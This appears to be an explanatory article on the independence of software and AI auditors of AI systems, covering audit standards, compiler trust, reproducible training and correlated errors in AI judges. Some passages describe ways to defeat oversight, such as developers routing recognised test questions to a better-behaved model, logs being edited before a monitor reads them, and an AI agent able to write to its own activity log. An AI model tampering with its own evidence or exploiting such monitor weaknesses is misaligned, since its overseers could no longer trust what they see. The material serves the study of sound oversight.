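# Independence and conflicts of interest in software-based auditing of AI systems

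## What it means for a software auditor to be independent

In an audit, a qualified person or organisation systematically checks somebody else's claims or conduct and reports the result to people who could not easily check for themselves. Accountants do this with company books, and engineers do it with flight software. More recently, auditors have begun to audit AI systems, testing, for instance, whether a chatbot gives out dangerous chemistry information or a hiring tool marks women down.

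A popular AI model writes more in an hour than anyone could read in a lifetime, so auditors pass much of the testing and reading to other programs, some of which are AI models themselves. How much to trust these programs depends partly on how well they work and partly on their independence, meaning their freedom from ties to the party being audited. The ties that matter for a human auditor are mostly financial and personal. A program can have other ties, since the audited company may have supplied its code or may own the computer it runs on.

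### The parties to an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes how to audit the companies that build the most capable AI models. It defines an audit as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the relevant standards, or both. The work can include verification, which means confirming a specific claim (such as how much computing power went into training a model), and evaluation, which means measuring the properties of a system or company. The definition from ISO, the international standards body, adds that the people who do the checking must not be responsible for the thing they check (reprinted in *Audit*, a glossary entry from ERA, a European railway agency).

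An audit normally has three parties. *Three party relationship*, a guide from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), names them as the responsible party, the practitioner and the users. In an AI audit, the responsible party is the audited party, meaning the developer, operator or AI system whose claims or behaviour are in question. The practitioner is the auditor, the person or organisation that answers for the finding. The users are those who rely on the finding, such as customers, insurers, regulators or the public. Under the framework that ICAEW's *The five elements* summarises, an engagement qualifies only if the report has at least one intended user besides the responsible party.

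Either the audited party or the users may hire the auditor. The auditor has to demonstrate independence in both cases, but the pressures differ. For example, a bank that hires an auditor to examine its software supplier wants to hear about faults, while a supplier that hires an auditor to reassure the bank would rather there were none.

The usual terms classify audits by who conducts them and for whom. Draft auditing guidance from ISO (2025) uses "first party" for an organisation's internal audits, "second party" for its audits of suppliers and other outside parties, and "third party" for audits by a separate body, such as certification audits. An AI developer's safety team conducts a first-party audit when it tests a model before release. A hospital conducts a second-party audit when it tests a diagnostic model it is considering buying, and the audit is third-party if a testing body that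 neither sells nor buys the model does the work. First-party audits also include those conducted on the organisation's behalf, as ERA's text of the definition shows, so a developer that hires consultants to do its internal audit still has a first-party audit.

*Independent Evaluations* (NTIA, 2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, credits first-party audits, or self-assessments, with having better access to relevant material and improving how companies manage risk. It also concludes that they are unlikely to be enough, since organisations may go easier on themselves than outsiders would. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) adds that outsiders don't see internal audits as credible, partly because companies conduct them in different ways and rarely share the results. Third-party auditors tend to have less access. Even when they have no conflict of interest,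 they may be unable to see what they need to judge the risk, as Brundage and colleagues point out.

### Programs that do the observing

A software observer is a program, possibly an AI model, that watches or tests another system and reports on it without a human or separate hardware making the observation. Four kinds are common.

The simplest software auditor is a fixed test script. It might send a model the same four hundred medical questions every week, compare the replies with an answer key and print a score. A log monitor checks the record of what a system does in use, and might raise an alarm whenever an AI coding agent tries to open a file of passwords. An AI judge is a model that grades another model's output, for example by deciding whether a chatbot's reply to a distressed teenager was safe. Auditors use a model to grade such replies because no answer key could list every acceptable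 one. Other software auditors are AI agents that probe another model, choosing each move based on the last reply. Such an agent might ask a bank's chatbot for a stranger's balance, be refused, and try again while posing as the stranger's son.

AI judges can handle the widest range of behaviour of any software auditor, but they are also the hardest to check. A competent programmer can read a short test script in an afternoon and know what it will and won't catch, but an AI judge's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read in this way.

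### Three ways to depend on the audited party

A software observer can fail because it works poorly, and independence does not fix that. Dependence causes other failures. The people responsible for the observer may have a reason to overlook problems. The observer may have the same fault it is meant to detect. The audited party may give it false or incomplete evidence. Each of these problems requires a different kind of independence.

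*Independence of incentives* means that an auditor's findings do not affect what it gains or loses from the audited party. People usually call the lack of it a conflict of interest. IESBA (2025), the board that writes the international ethics code for accountants, describes two situations that might create one. In the first, an accountant works on a matter for two or more parties whose interests in it clash. In the second, the accountant's own interest clashes with that of the party they work for. An auditor who depends on the audited party for income is in much the same position as the second accountant, because readers of the report want the truth and the auditor wants the contract renewed.

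People choose a test script's questions, set its passing score, and decide whether to publish the results, and they can have financial interests even though the script has none. A testing firm that earns most of its revenue from one developer could set a monitor's alarm threshold a little too high without anyone lying.

Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for organisations that test AI models, want auditors' payment never to depend on the result. They don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still suspect that future work or continued access to the developer's systems depends on a favourable report. They also want auditors to avoid relying heavily on any one client. Other professions often limit a single client to 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees, which may be hard to achieve in a field with so few large developers. Many of the people who understand these systems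 best hold equity in the companies that make them, so the proposal bars only lead auditors from holding direct equity in the company they are auditing and asks other team members to disclose theirs.

*Independence of code* means that the auditor and the audited system share no model, tools or other components that would make them fail together. When two systems miss the same fault for the same reason, engineers call it a common-mode failure. Suppose a developer trains two models on the same medical texts, and the texts give a wrong dose for a drug. If one model recommends that dose and the other grades the answer, the grade will probably be high, even if everyone involved is honest.

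The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) divides a checking team's independence into technical, managerial and financial parts. Technical independence requires people who did not help develop the software, and the team must use or develop its own test and analysis tools. Where separate tools are impractical (few teams can afford to build a second flight simulator), the team should run extra tests on the tools it shares with the developers, in case those tools mask errors. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance* reproduces a definition from a later NASA standard that keeps the three parts but describes technical independence only in terms of personnel and their fresh perspective. The older definition is more useful for software that checks software because it covers the team's tools as well as its people.

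*Independence of position* means that the auditor observes from a place where the audited party cannot alter what the auditor sees or records. Financial auditors face the same problem with documents. Under PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone. For example, a bank statement sent directly by the bank is generally more reliable than one that has passed through the client's finance department. For financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2025, the standard explicitly requires auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that they receive in electronic form through the company (PCAOB, 2025).

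A developer can deceive an auditor by having them test the wrong model. An auditor who sends questions over the internet to a developer's computers can't tell from the answers alone which model produced them or what safety settings it had. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to verify that the system they evaluated matches the one in use. Partial evidence is harder to deal with, because an auditor can inspect every model on a list and never learn that the list was incomplete. They call this the completeness problem. They set out four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026.

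An auditor can have one kind of independence and lack the others. For example, the incentives of a university laboratory that tests a company's chatbot using public grants seem fine. But if the laboratory grades the replies with another model from the same company, it lacks independence of code, and if it can reach the chatbot only through the company's servers, its position is also weak. The same problem occurs in human institutions. At the time of the Shuttle review, the safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle program because it reported to the center's director, but the program provided part of the office's funding for its safety work. A yes-or-no judgment describes such cases poorly, and one proposal is to grade independence numerically instead.

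Distance between auditors and developers can have drawbacks. The National Research Council reports that, in the Air Force's experience, the further a checking team was from the developers' daily work, the longer its findings took to reach them. A team inside the development group can pass on a warning the same day, but its members also feel their colleagues' disapproval and may go along with a bad group decision without realizing it.

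### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditing also distinguishes independence of mind from independence in appearance, and IESBA requires both. Auditors have independence of mind when they can reach a conclusion unaffected by influences that compromise professional judgement. American regulators call this independence "in fact". Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed outsider would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had been impaired.

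The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, explained in a 2000 rule why auditors must be independent in appearance as well as in fact. Independence is a mental state, and other people can generally assess a mental state only through external facts. Direct evidence of bias, such as an email in which an auditor promises to overlook a loss, is rare. The rule therefore disqualifies an auditor if there is actual bias, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor couldn't judge impartially. An auditor married to the client's finance director may be scrupulously fair and still fail on appearance. Because people can judge appearances differently, the SEC used the "reasonable investor", an objective standard already familiar from securities law.

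The same reasoning helps explain why professional codes focus largely on people and money. The independence rules for audits in the IESBA code have sections on fees, gifts, loans, shareholdings, lawsuits, family ties, former jobs and long acquaintance with a client. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *SEC updates auditor independence rule*, the American rule likewise restricts financial, employment and business relationships. A traditional audit depends most on a person's judgement, and money, affection and fear are usually what distorts it. These influences also tend to leave records that regulators can check, such as shareholdings, whereas nobody can inspect an auditor's conscience.

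The IESBA code lists undue reliance on technology among the things that can compromise objectivity, and warns of "automation bias", the tendency to favour a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. For accountants who work inside companies, it also lists a self-review threat, the danger of misjudging one's own earlier work, when the accountant or the employer helped to design the technology. This is close to the idea that software itself can be independent, but these provisions concern the tool's effect on the accountant's judgement, and the code binds the accountant rather than the tool.

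### What changes when the auditor is a program

A program owns no shares, has no relatives at the client and holds no professional licence, so most of the rules on people and money can apply only to those who build it, run it or pay for it. But part of its independence in fact can be inspected, because an outsider can read a test script line by line, whereas nobody can read an accountant's state of mind.

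Reading the script shows only what one copy of it contains. Whoever controls the computer that runs the audit can change the program or its inputs. The operator of a log monitor can raise its alarm threshold, or delete damaging entries before the monitor reads them. A developer that recognises an auditor's test questions can route them to a better-behaved model. Someone can also edit the score afterwards, without touching the program or its inputs.

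People forge documents for human auditors too, but a human auditor can telephone the bank or turn up unannounced, and knows when someone has refused them access. A monitor that receives half a log will treat it as complete unless somebody has built in a way to detect the missing part. Tampering doesn't require a dishonest company. If an AI coding agent has permission to write to the folder that holds its own activity log, the AI system being audited controls the evidence.

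Running the observer on the auditor's own computer protects the program but not its inputs, which still come from the audited party. Moving the audited model there too would solve more of the problem, but developers treat their models as trade secrets and rarely want to hand them over. Each side would therefore prefer to run the test on its own machine. One way around this is attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of which code it is running, though a genuine signature doesn't show that the code was a good test.

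## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

An outsider who reads a test script is reading source code, the text programmers write. The computer runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that people can barely read. A compiler translates source code into an executable. (Some languages use an interpreter instead, but the interpreter is usually a compiled executable.) Reading the source therefore shows what a program does only if the compiler translated it faithfully.

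Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, made this problem famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He argued that reading source code cannot show that a program is safe if someone has compromised the tool that builds it. Reading the compiler's own source isn't enough either. A compiler is itself an executable, and its makers often build it with an earlier version of the same compiler, so the executable can be compromised even when its source is clean.

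Thompson tried this attack on another group at Bell Labs. His version had a bug that made the compiler one byte longer every time the group rebuilt it. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the group noticed the growth and eventually broke the hidden code by tinkering, but Thompson isn't sure they ever understood what they had found.

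The obvious remedies don't work. Users who compile everything themselves still need a compiler, and that compiler may be compromised too. Compiling the source with two different compilers and comparing the executables doesn't work either, because even two uncompromised compilers normally produce different files, and no general procedure can decide whether two different files behave identically.

### Compiling twice

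In 1998, the programmer Henry Spencer posted a few sentences describing a way around this. Wheeler (2009) worked out the details in his doctoral dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. He proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on real compilers.

Suppose a tester has a suspect compiler A, the source code s that A supposedly came from, and an unrelated compiler T. Write C(s, X) for the executable that compiler X produces from source s. In the simplest case, A's makers say that A is the result of the compiler compiling its own source. The tester then does the following:

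1. Compile s with T. The result, C(s, T), is a new compiler.
2. Compile s again, this time with the new compiler. The result is C(s, C(s, T)).
3. Compare C(s, C(s, T)) with A, bit for bit.

The new compiler from step 1 will almost certainly not match A, because compilers differ in the machine instructions they generate. But it should behave as A does, because both are supposed to implement s. Wheeler gives the example of a tiny program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two C compilers will turn it into different files that both print 4. Here the program is a compiler, so its output is another executable. If A does only what s specifies, step 2 should reproduce A exactly. If A contains something that isn't in s, the rebuilt compiler will differ from A, because it was built using T and will lack the addition.

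Sometimes a different "parent" compiler produced A. The tester then compiles the parent's source in step 1 and A's source in step 2.

Wheeler's formal proof has two main results. If the files match and the assumptions hold, A corresponds to its source. If A has not been tampered with and conditions are normal, the files always match, so a mismatch means that at least one assumption is false, though it doesn't show which one. The theorem prover Prover9 found the proofs, and a separate program, Ivy, checked them.

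### What has to be true

The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise a compiler that hasn't been tampered with could fail the comparison, for example because it writes the time of day into its output. T doesn't have to be deterministic, as long as the compiler it produces works correctly.

The tester also needs the matching source, including the build settings, any supporting files that end up in the executable, and sometimes even the name of the folder the original developers worked in. If the version is wrong, the test compares A with a compiler built from source that A was never claimed to come from.

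T must compile s correctly and must not have the same hidden defect as A. The tester must run the test on a machine that will not falsify the result, and compare the files with a tool that will not falsify it either. The file tested must be the one that people run.

T doesn't need to be a good compiler in general. It has to handle only one program, so it can be slow, lack most features or have bugs that s never triggers. It could even contain malicious code aimed at something else. A bug in T that does affect s would probably cause a mismatch, which takes the tester time to investigate but doesn't let a bad compiler pass. A bad compiler would pass only if T introduced exactly the same change. Programs written separately do sometimes fail together, and Wheeler accepts that two compilers could make the same honest mistake. But a self-perpetuating compromise takes deliberate and intricate programming,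 so two unrelated compilers are very unlikely to have the same one by accident.

Using T only to check A means that an attacker has to compromise both compilers. If T replaced A, everyone would have to trust T completely.

### The compilers Wheeler tested

Wheeler started with tcc, a small C compiler, using the much larger GNU compiler GCC as T. The files did not match at first. After a long search, he found two innocent causes. One was a bug in how tcc converted certain small numbers, which made it choose longer machine instructions than necessary. The other was a pair of unused bytes that tcc never set, so they held whatever was already in memory. He patched the source to avoid both problems, and the files then matched exactly.

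He next tested two small Lisp compilers from earlier research by Wolfgang Goerigk, who had deliberately corrupted one of them. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so the ordinary check of having a compiler rebuild itself would not have caught the corruption. The output of diverse double-compiling matched the clean compiler but not the corrupted one, and the differences between the files showed where the planted code was.

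The largest test used Intel's commercial compiler as T to check GCC's C compiler. Wheeler and a colleague first hoped to check the GCC that came with Fedora, a version of Linux, but Fedora's developers had not recorded enough about how they built it. Wheeler instead built GCC 3.0.4, an old version that Intel's compiler could handle. This test failed at first, partly because GCC's build process reused a library that its documentation said it would rebuild, so the resulting compiler mixed the output of two others. Once he corrected the process, the results were identical.

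The tests show that the method can catch a fault planted in a small compiler and can handle a compiler of industrial size, but they don't show that it can catch a planted fault in a compiler of that size. The GCC result also doesn't apply to the copies most people were using, because Wheeler built his own copy for the experiment.

The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler meant as a clean starting point for rebuilding a whole operating system, later applied the method to a compiler of their own. They rebuilt it on three versions of Linux with three versions of GCC and got the same file each time. Wheeler welcomed this but thought it added only limited confidence, since the three systems shared many components and all used GCC. The developers later also used tcc.

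### Reproducible builds

Wheeler's trouble with Fedora was common: for most software, nobody outside the original developers could recreate the distributed file exactly, and often the developers couldn't either. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, build environment and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk on the effort to make Debian (another version of Linux) reproducible, Levsen (2026) says the usual obstacles are embedded times and folder names.

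Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now stops a package from moving towards the next release if it is new and nobody can reproduce it, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. There are exemptions, and older packages that fail can stay for now. Levsen reported that about 97 percent of packages for ordinary PC processors in the upcoming release were reproducible. He also asked his audience, "do you really want to put all your trust in me???", and encouraged others to run their own rebuilding servers, of which Debian had five or six.

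Independent rebuilding can expose tampering with a program on the original build machine. It doesn't solve Thompson's problem, because rebuilders who use the same compromised compiler will all get the same compromised file. Diverse double-compiling requires both reproducibility and a second compiler from a different source.

Neither method shows that a program is safe, because malicious or faulty source will produce a malicious or faulty executable every time. A match only means that people can judge the program by reading its source.

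### Who checks the checker

A sceptic can ask who checked T. The tester could apply diverse double-compiling to T, but that would require another compiler, which would itself need checking. Eventually the tester would run out of compilers or reuse an earlier one, and would need some other reason for confidence.

Wheeler's main answer is diversity. T might come from a different company, run on a different kind of processor, or be much older than A. An old compiler is unlikely to contain a trap for a program written after it, provided the tester has an untouched copy. For GCC, Wheeler points out that Intel was a separate organisation and would have risked a copyright case by copying much of GCC's code, so one attacker would probably have had to plant different code in two places.

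The tester also chooses T after the attacker has acted. To be sure of escaping detection, the attacker has to compromise every compiler the tester might pick, with exactly the same effect on s. The tester could even write a simple compiler and keep it secret until the test. So software can check software, but the conclusion depends on the choice of T and the machine that runs the test, both of which are outside the suspect's control. In the terms used for auditors, the test gets its independence of code from T and its independence of position from the tester's own machine.

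The hardware could still be compromised. Thompson warned that faults get harder to find at lower levels, down to the microcode inside a processor. Educated Guesswork's *Do you know what your computer is running?* gives the example of a solid-state drive, which contains a small computer. An attacker could reprogram that computer to supply a malicious file when the main processor loads a program and a harmless one when somebody inspects the drive. Wheeler's method can check an operating system and much of this low-level software if the tester has the source code. Chips are harder to check because they have small physical defects and there is no simple way to establish that two are identical. In practice, people accept some part of the system without checking it, often by trusting a chip's manufacturer.

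### Can anyone recompile an AI model?

An AI model's weights, the numbers set during training, have no readable source code. The nearest equivalent is the training data together with the training program and its settings, and the nearest equivalent to recompiling is retraining the model.

The second model usually will not match the first. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 when added from left to right, but 101 when the two small numbers are added first. AI chips divide long sums among thousands of parallel units, and different chips divide them differently. These tiny differences build up. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two training runs that differ only in such effects produce meaningfully different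 models.

Engineers have made a lot of progress in making AI computations repeatable. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, reproduced training exactly on three types of NVIDIA chip, for models of up to 117 million weights. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic software that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built for training and running a far larger model, partly to make faults easier to find. But an outside auditor may have different machines from the developer's, so repeatability on the developer's machines alone is not enough.

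In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) went further with a model of 1.6 billion weights. Their company, Gensyn, wrote software that fixes the order of every sum and of the training data on any hardware. Anyone can replay a single training step on an ordinary NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or a standard processor, and check that the result matches the published record exactly. The whole run is too long for one such machine, so the plan is for many auditors to certify individual steps. An attacker could still plant a hidden behaviour in a step that nobody replays, since this may take only a few pieces of data.

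Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *CertiSum* that the method takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. Their own method computes sums exactly, so the order of addition no longer matters. In 200-step runs of a model with 8 billion weights, it gave identical results on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In separate timing tests on AMD chips, it made each step with larger inputs take 12 to 61 percent longer. A full training run has far more than 200 steps, but these results support the view in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) that exact reproduction is a tractable engineering problem.

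Replaying a training run with the developer's own software is closer to a reproducible build than to diverse double-compiling. If Gensyn's arithmetic library had a fault that behaved the same way on every chip, the original run and the replay would still agree. An auditor would come closer to Wheeler's test by writing separate training software and getting the same weights. Exact sums should make this easier because they are the same in any order, so the auditor wouldn't have to copy the developer's order of addition.

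Most leading developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders lack the matching source. Wheeler suggested that for proprietary software, a trusted organisation could do the check privately and publish digital fingerprints of the matching source and executable. A similar organisation could check a closed model, though it would need access to the data and a great deal of computing power.

Even a perfect match would establish less for an AI model than for a compiler. It would show that the weights came from the declared data and training program, ruling out secret additions to the data or later changes to the weights. But while a programmer can read a compiler's source to find out what the compiler does, nobody can read a model's training data and work out how the model will answer a distressed teenager. Auditors have to run the model and grade its answers, often with another model that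 may make the same mistakes.

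## AI judges that make the same mistakes as the models they judge

Software engineers faced shared mistakes long before AI judges existed, when they hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams each write the same program.

N-version programming dates from 1978, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Teams write separate versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all on the same input and uses the majority answer. Airbus ran two versions of the software that controls the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner, and a disagreement between them disconnected the system and left the crew with backup procedures. Some engineers also wanted to use a second version for testing. They would run both versions on a huge number of inputs and count an answer as correct whenever the two agreed, which saved working out the right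 answers by hand. Auditors who trust a verdict because several AI judges agree on it reason the same way.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

N-version programming depends on separately written programs seldom failing on the same input. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this with 27 programs written from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine of the programs and students at the University of California, Irvine wrote eighteen. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

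Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of inputs. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 127 of the million inputs, given their failure rates. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

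Sharing a university doesn't explain the result. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. The Irvine program failed only 936 times in all, so if the two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

Some students had made the same mistake. Each program had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line, which can be done by measuring the angle they form. The points are in line if the angle is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs.

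The programs were short, most of the students had little professional experience, and everyone worked on the same problem. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. Knight and Leveson had argued that engineers who assume independence may overestimate how reliable the combined system is, not that the method is useless. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't show whether the independence assumption holds for life-critical software, because such software must fail so rarely.

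### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee explained in 1985 that programmers who never communicate can write programs that fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others.

An input's difficulty is the share of programs that would fail on it, out of all those competent programmers might write for the task. Two programs written separately both fail on an input with probability equal to its difficulty squared. Averaged over all inputs, this probability equals the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The square of the average difficulty is the rate at which both would fail if their failures were independent. Separately written programs therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

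For example, suppose that one input in a hundred is hard, that each program has an even chance of failing on a hard input, and that no program fails on the others. Each program then fails on 0.5 percent of inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.0025 percent of inputs, but they actually both fail on 0.25 percent, a hundred times as often. Littlewood and Miller later showed that teams can do better by using different methods, since an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another.

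The same reasoning applies to AI judges. Suppose judge A misses a fault with probability pA and judge B misses it with probability pB. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss faults independently. Then:

P(both miss) = pA·pB + ρ√(pA(1−pA)pB(1−pB))

The first term is the chance that both judges miss a fault if they are independent. The second is the extra chance that comes from their tendency to miss the same faults. The second term follows from the definition of correlation, because √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If each judge misses 10 percent of faults, the first term is 1 percent and the square root in the second is 0.09. Both judges then miss 1 percent of faults if ρ = 0 and the same 10 percent if ρ = 1, in which case the second judge catches no faults that the first missed.

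### Judges that favour their own answers

A judge is most closely tied to the model it judges when a model judges its own answers. A developer comes close to this when it uses its own models to audit its models, as Anthropic does. Researchers use the term "self-preference" for a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good ones.

In an early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between their own summaries and those written by people or other models. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 also identified its own summaries 73.5 percent of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better, the models' preference for it rose correspondingly, which suggested that recognition might be causing the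 preference.

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better, which can easily be mistaken for bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Every model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who wrote them. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of competing answers, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first by a wide margin, so most of its preference for its own answers may be deserved.

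To hold quality fixed, Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven judges gave that answer. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. The gap was 2.94 places for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for the smaller Qwen model. The Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did, so a simple count of wins would have made them look unbiased.

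A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own answer over a correct one simply because it can't identify the correct one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asking the judge to choose again. They counted only the extra votes for the judge's own answer as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, 10.4 percent of the measured self-preference remained, and about half of the individual tests lost statistical significance. In a repeat of Panickssery's summary test, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's inferior summary.

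The two results are compatible because the studies make different comparisons. Ansari and colleagues compare different judges on the same answer, so their gap includes the effect of any belief or preference that shaped both a model's answer and its verdict. A wrong drug dose learned in training would contribute to the gap even if the model had no bias towards its own work. Roytburg and colleagues compare the same judge's verdicts on answers from different models, which removes much of this effect. They also tested older models, and some of the larger ones retained more of the bias. On a set of general knowledge questions, the largest Qwen model they tested still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 percentage points, compared with 3 for the smallest.

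Other measurements are mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern of judges being lenient towards their own model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a task designed to remove differences in style and quality, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know whose work they were scoring. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, even when the label was false. Hiding authorship is therefore sensible and easy, but it didn't remove self-preference in the medical study, where showing the judges the models' names slightly reduced it, by 0.09 places.

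An AI judge that approves a wrong answer lets the fault through whether the cause is bias or ignorance, but the remedy depends on the cause. A judge from another company can't favour its own answers if none are in the test, but it can still miss the error if it is ignorant of the same things as the first judge.

### Wrong in the same places

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. One dataset held the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a larger collection of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42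 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

These baselines are a little too low, because they assume that models are equally likely to choose any wrong option. Two unrelated models could choose the same one because it seems more plausible than the rest. But that wouldn't explain why models from the same company, or built on the same architecture, agreed on their errors more often than others. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between the two.

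Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This inflated the scores of models that were less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake itself. The inflation was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Models more accurate than the judge lost marks when they correctly answered questions the judge had got wrong.

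Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Two models that are each 95 percent accurate will agree on most questions simply because they are usually right, so the researchers needed a measure of similarity that allows for this. Theirs, called CAPA, is:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

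The expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A score of 0 means the pair agree no more than such models would, and 1 means they agree completely. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement. The measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.

Nine AI judges, working without an answer key, then graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions. The researchers had also asked the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure their accuracy. One Qwen judge passed 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51 percent to 41 percent. All nine judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that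 this is a correlation. Nobody has yet made a model less similar to its judge, without changing its abilities, to see whether its grades fall.

They also compared 130 models with others of about the same ability from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes. If this continues, AI judges will become less independent as auditors come to rely on them more.

### Nine judges, about two votes

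One response is to ask several judges and take a vote. How much this helps depends again on correlation. A pollster who interviews nine members of one family learns less about a town than one who interviews nine strangers, and survey statisticians have a formula for the loss. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth this many independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

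The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent errors divides their variance by n. Correlated errors cancel less, so the variance of their average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n−1)ρ. The effective number is the size of an independent panel whose average error would have the same variance.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct. Across 1,000 pairs, the average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The panel was equivalent to 2.35 and 2.48 independent judges on two similar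 tasks, and to 1.99 on a fourth, where the judges chose the better of two AI answers.

If nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones, then 9/(1 + 8ρ) = 2, so ρ = 0.4375. By the earlier formula, two judges that each miss 10 percent of faults will then both miss 0.01 + 0.4375 × 0.09, or about 4.9 percent. Two independent judges would both miss 1 percent. Adding more judges helps little because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, here about 2.3. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, derive a related floor on missed faults from the components that auditors share with the system they audit.

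Kohli's panel got 72.0 percent of the sentence pairs right, while a simulated panel of independent judges with the same error patterns got about 94 percent. The best single judge nearly matched the panel, at 71.8 percent, and on the other three tasks the best judge beat the panel. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02 percent.

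Some of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, and the majority label isn't always the only right answer. But even on pairs where at least 80 percent of the people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. Disagreement among people explained little of the gap between the panel and the simulation, so the pairs that all the models got wrong were often not the ones that people found hard.

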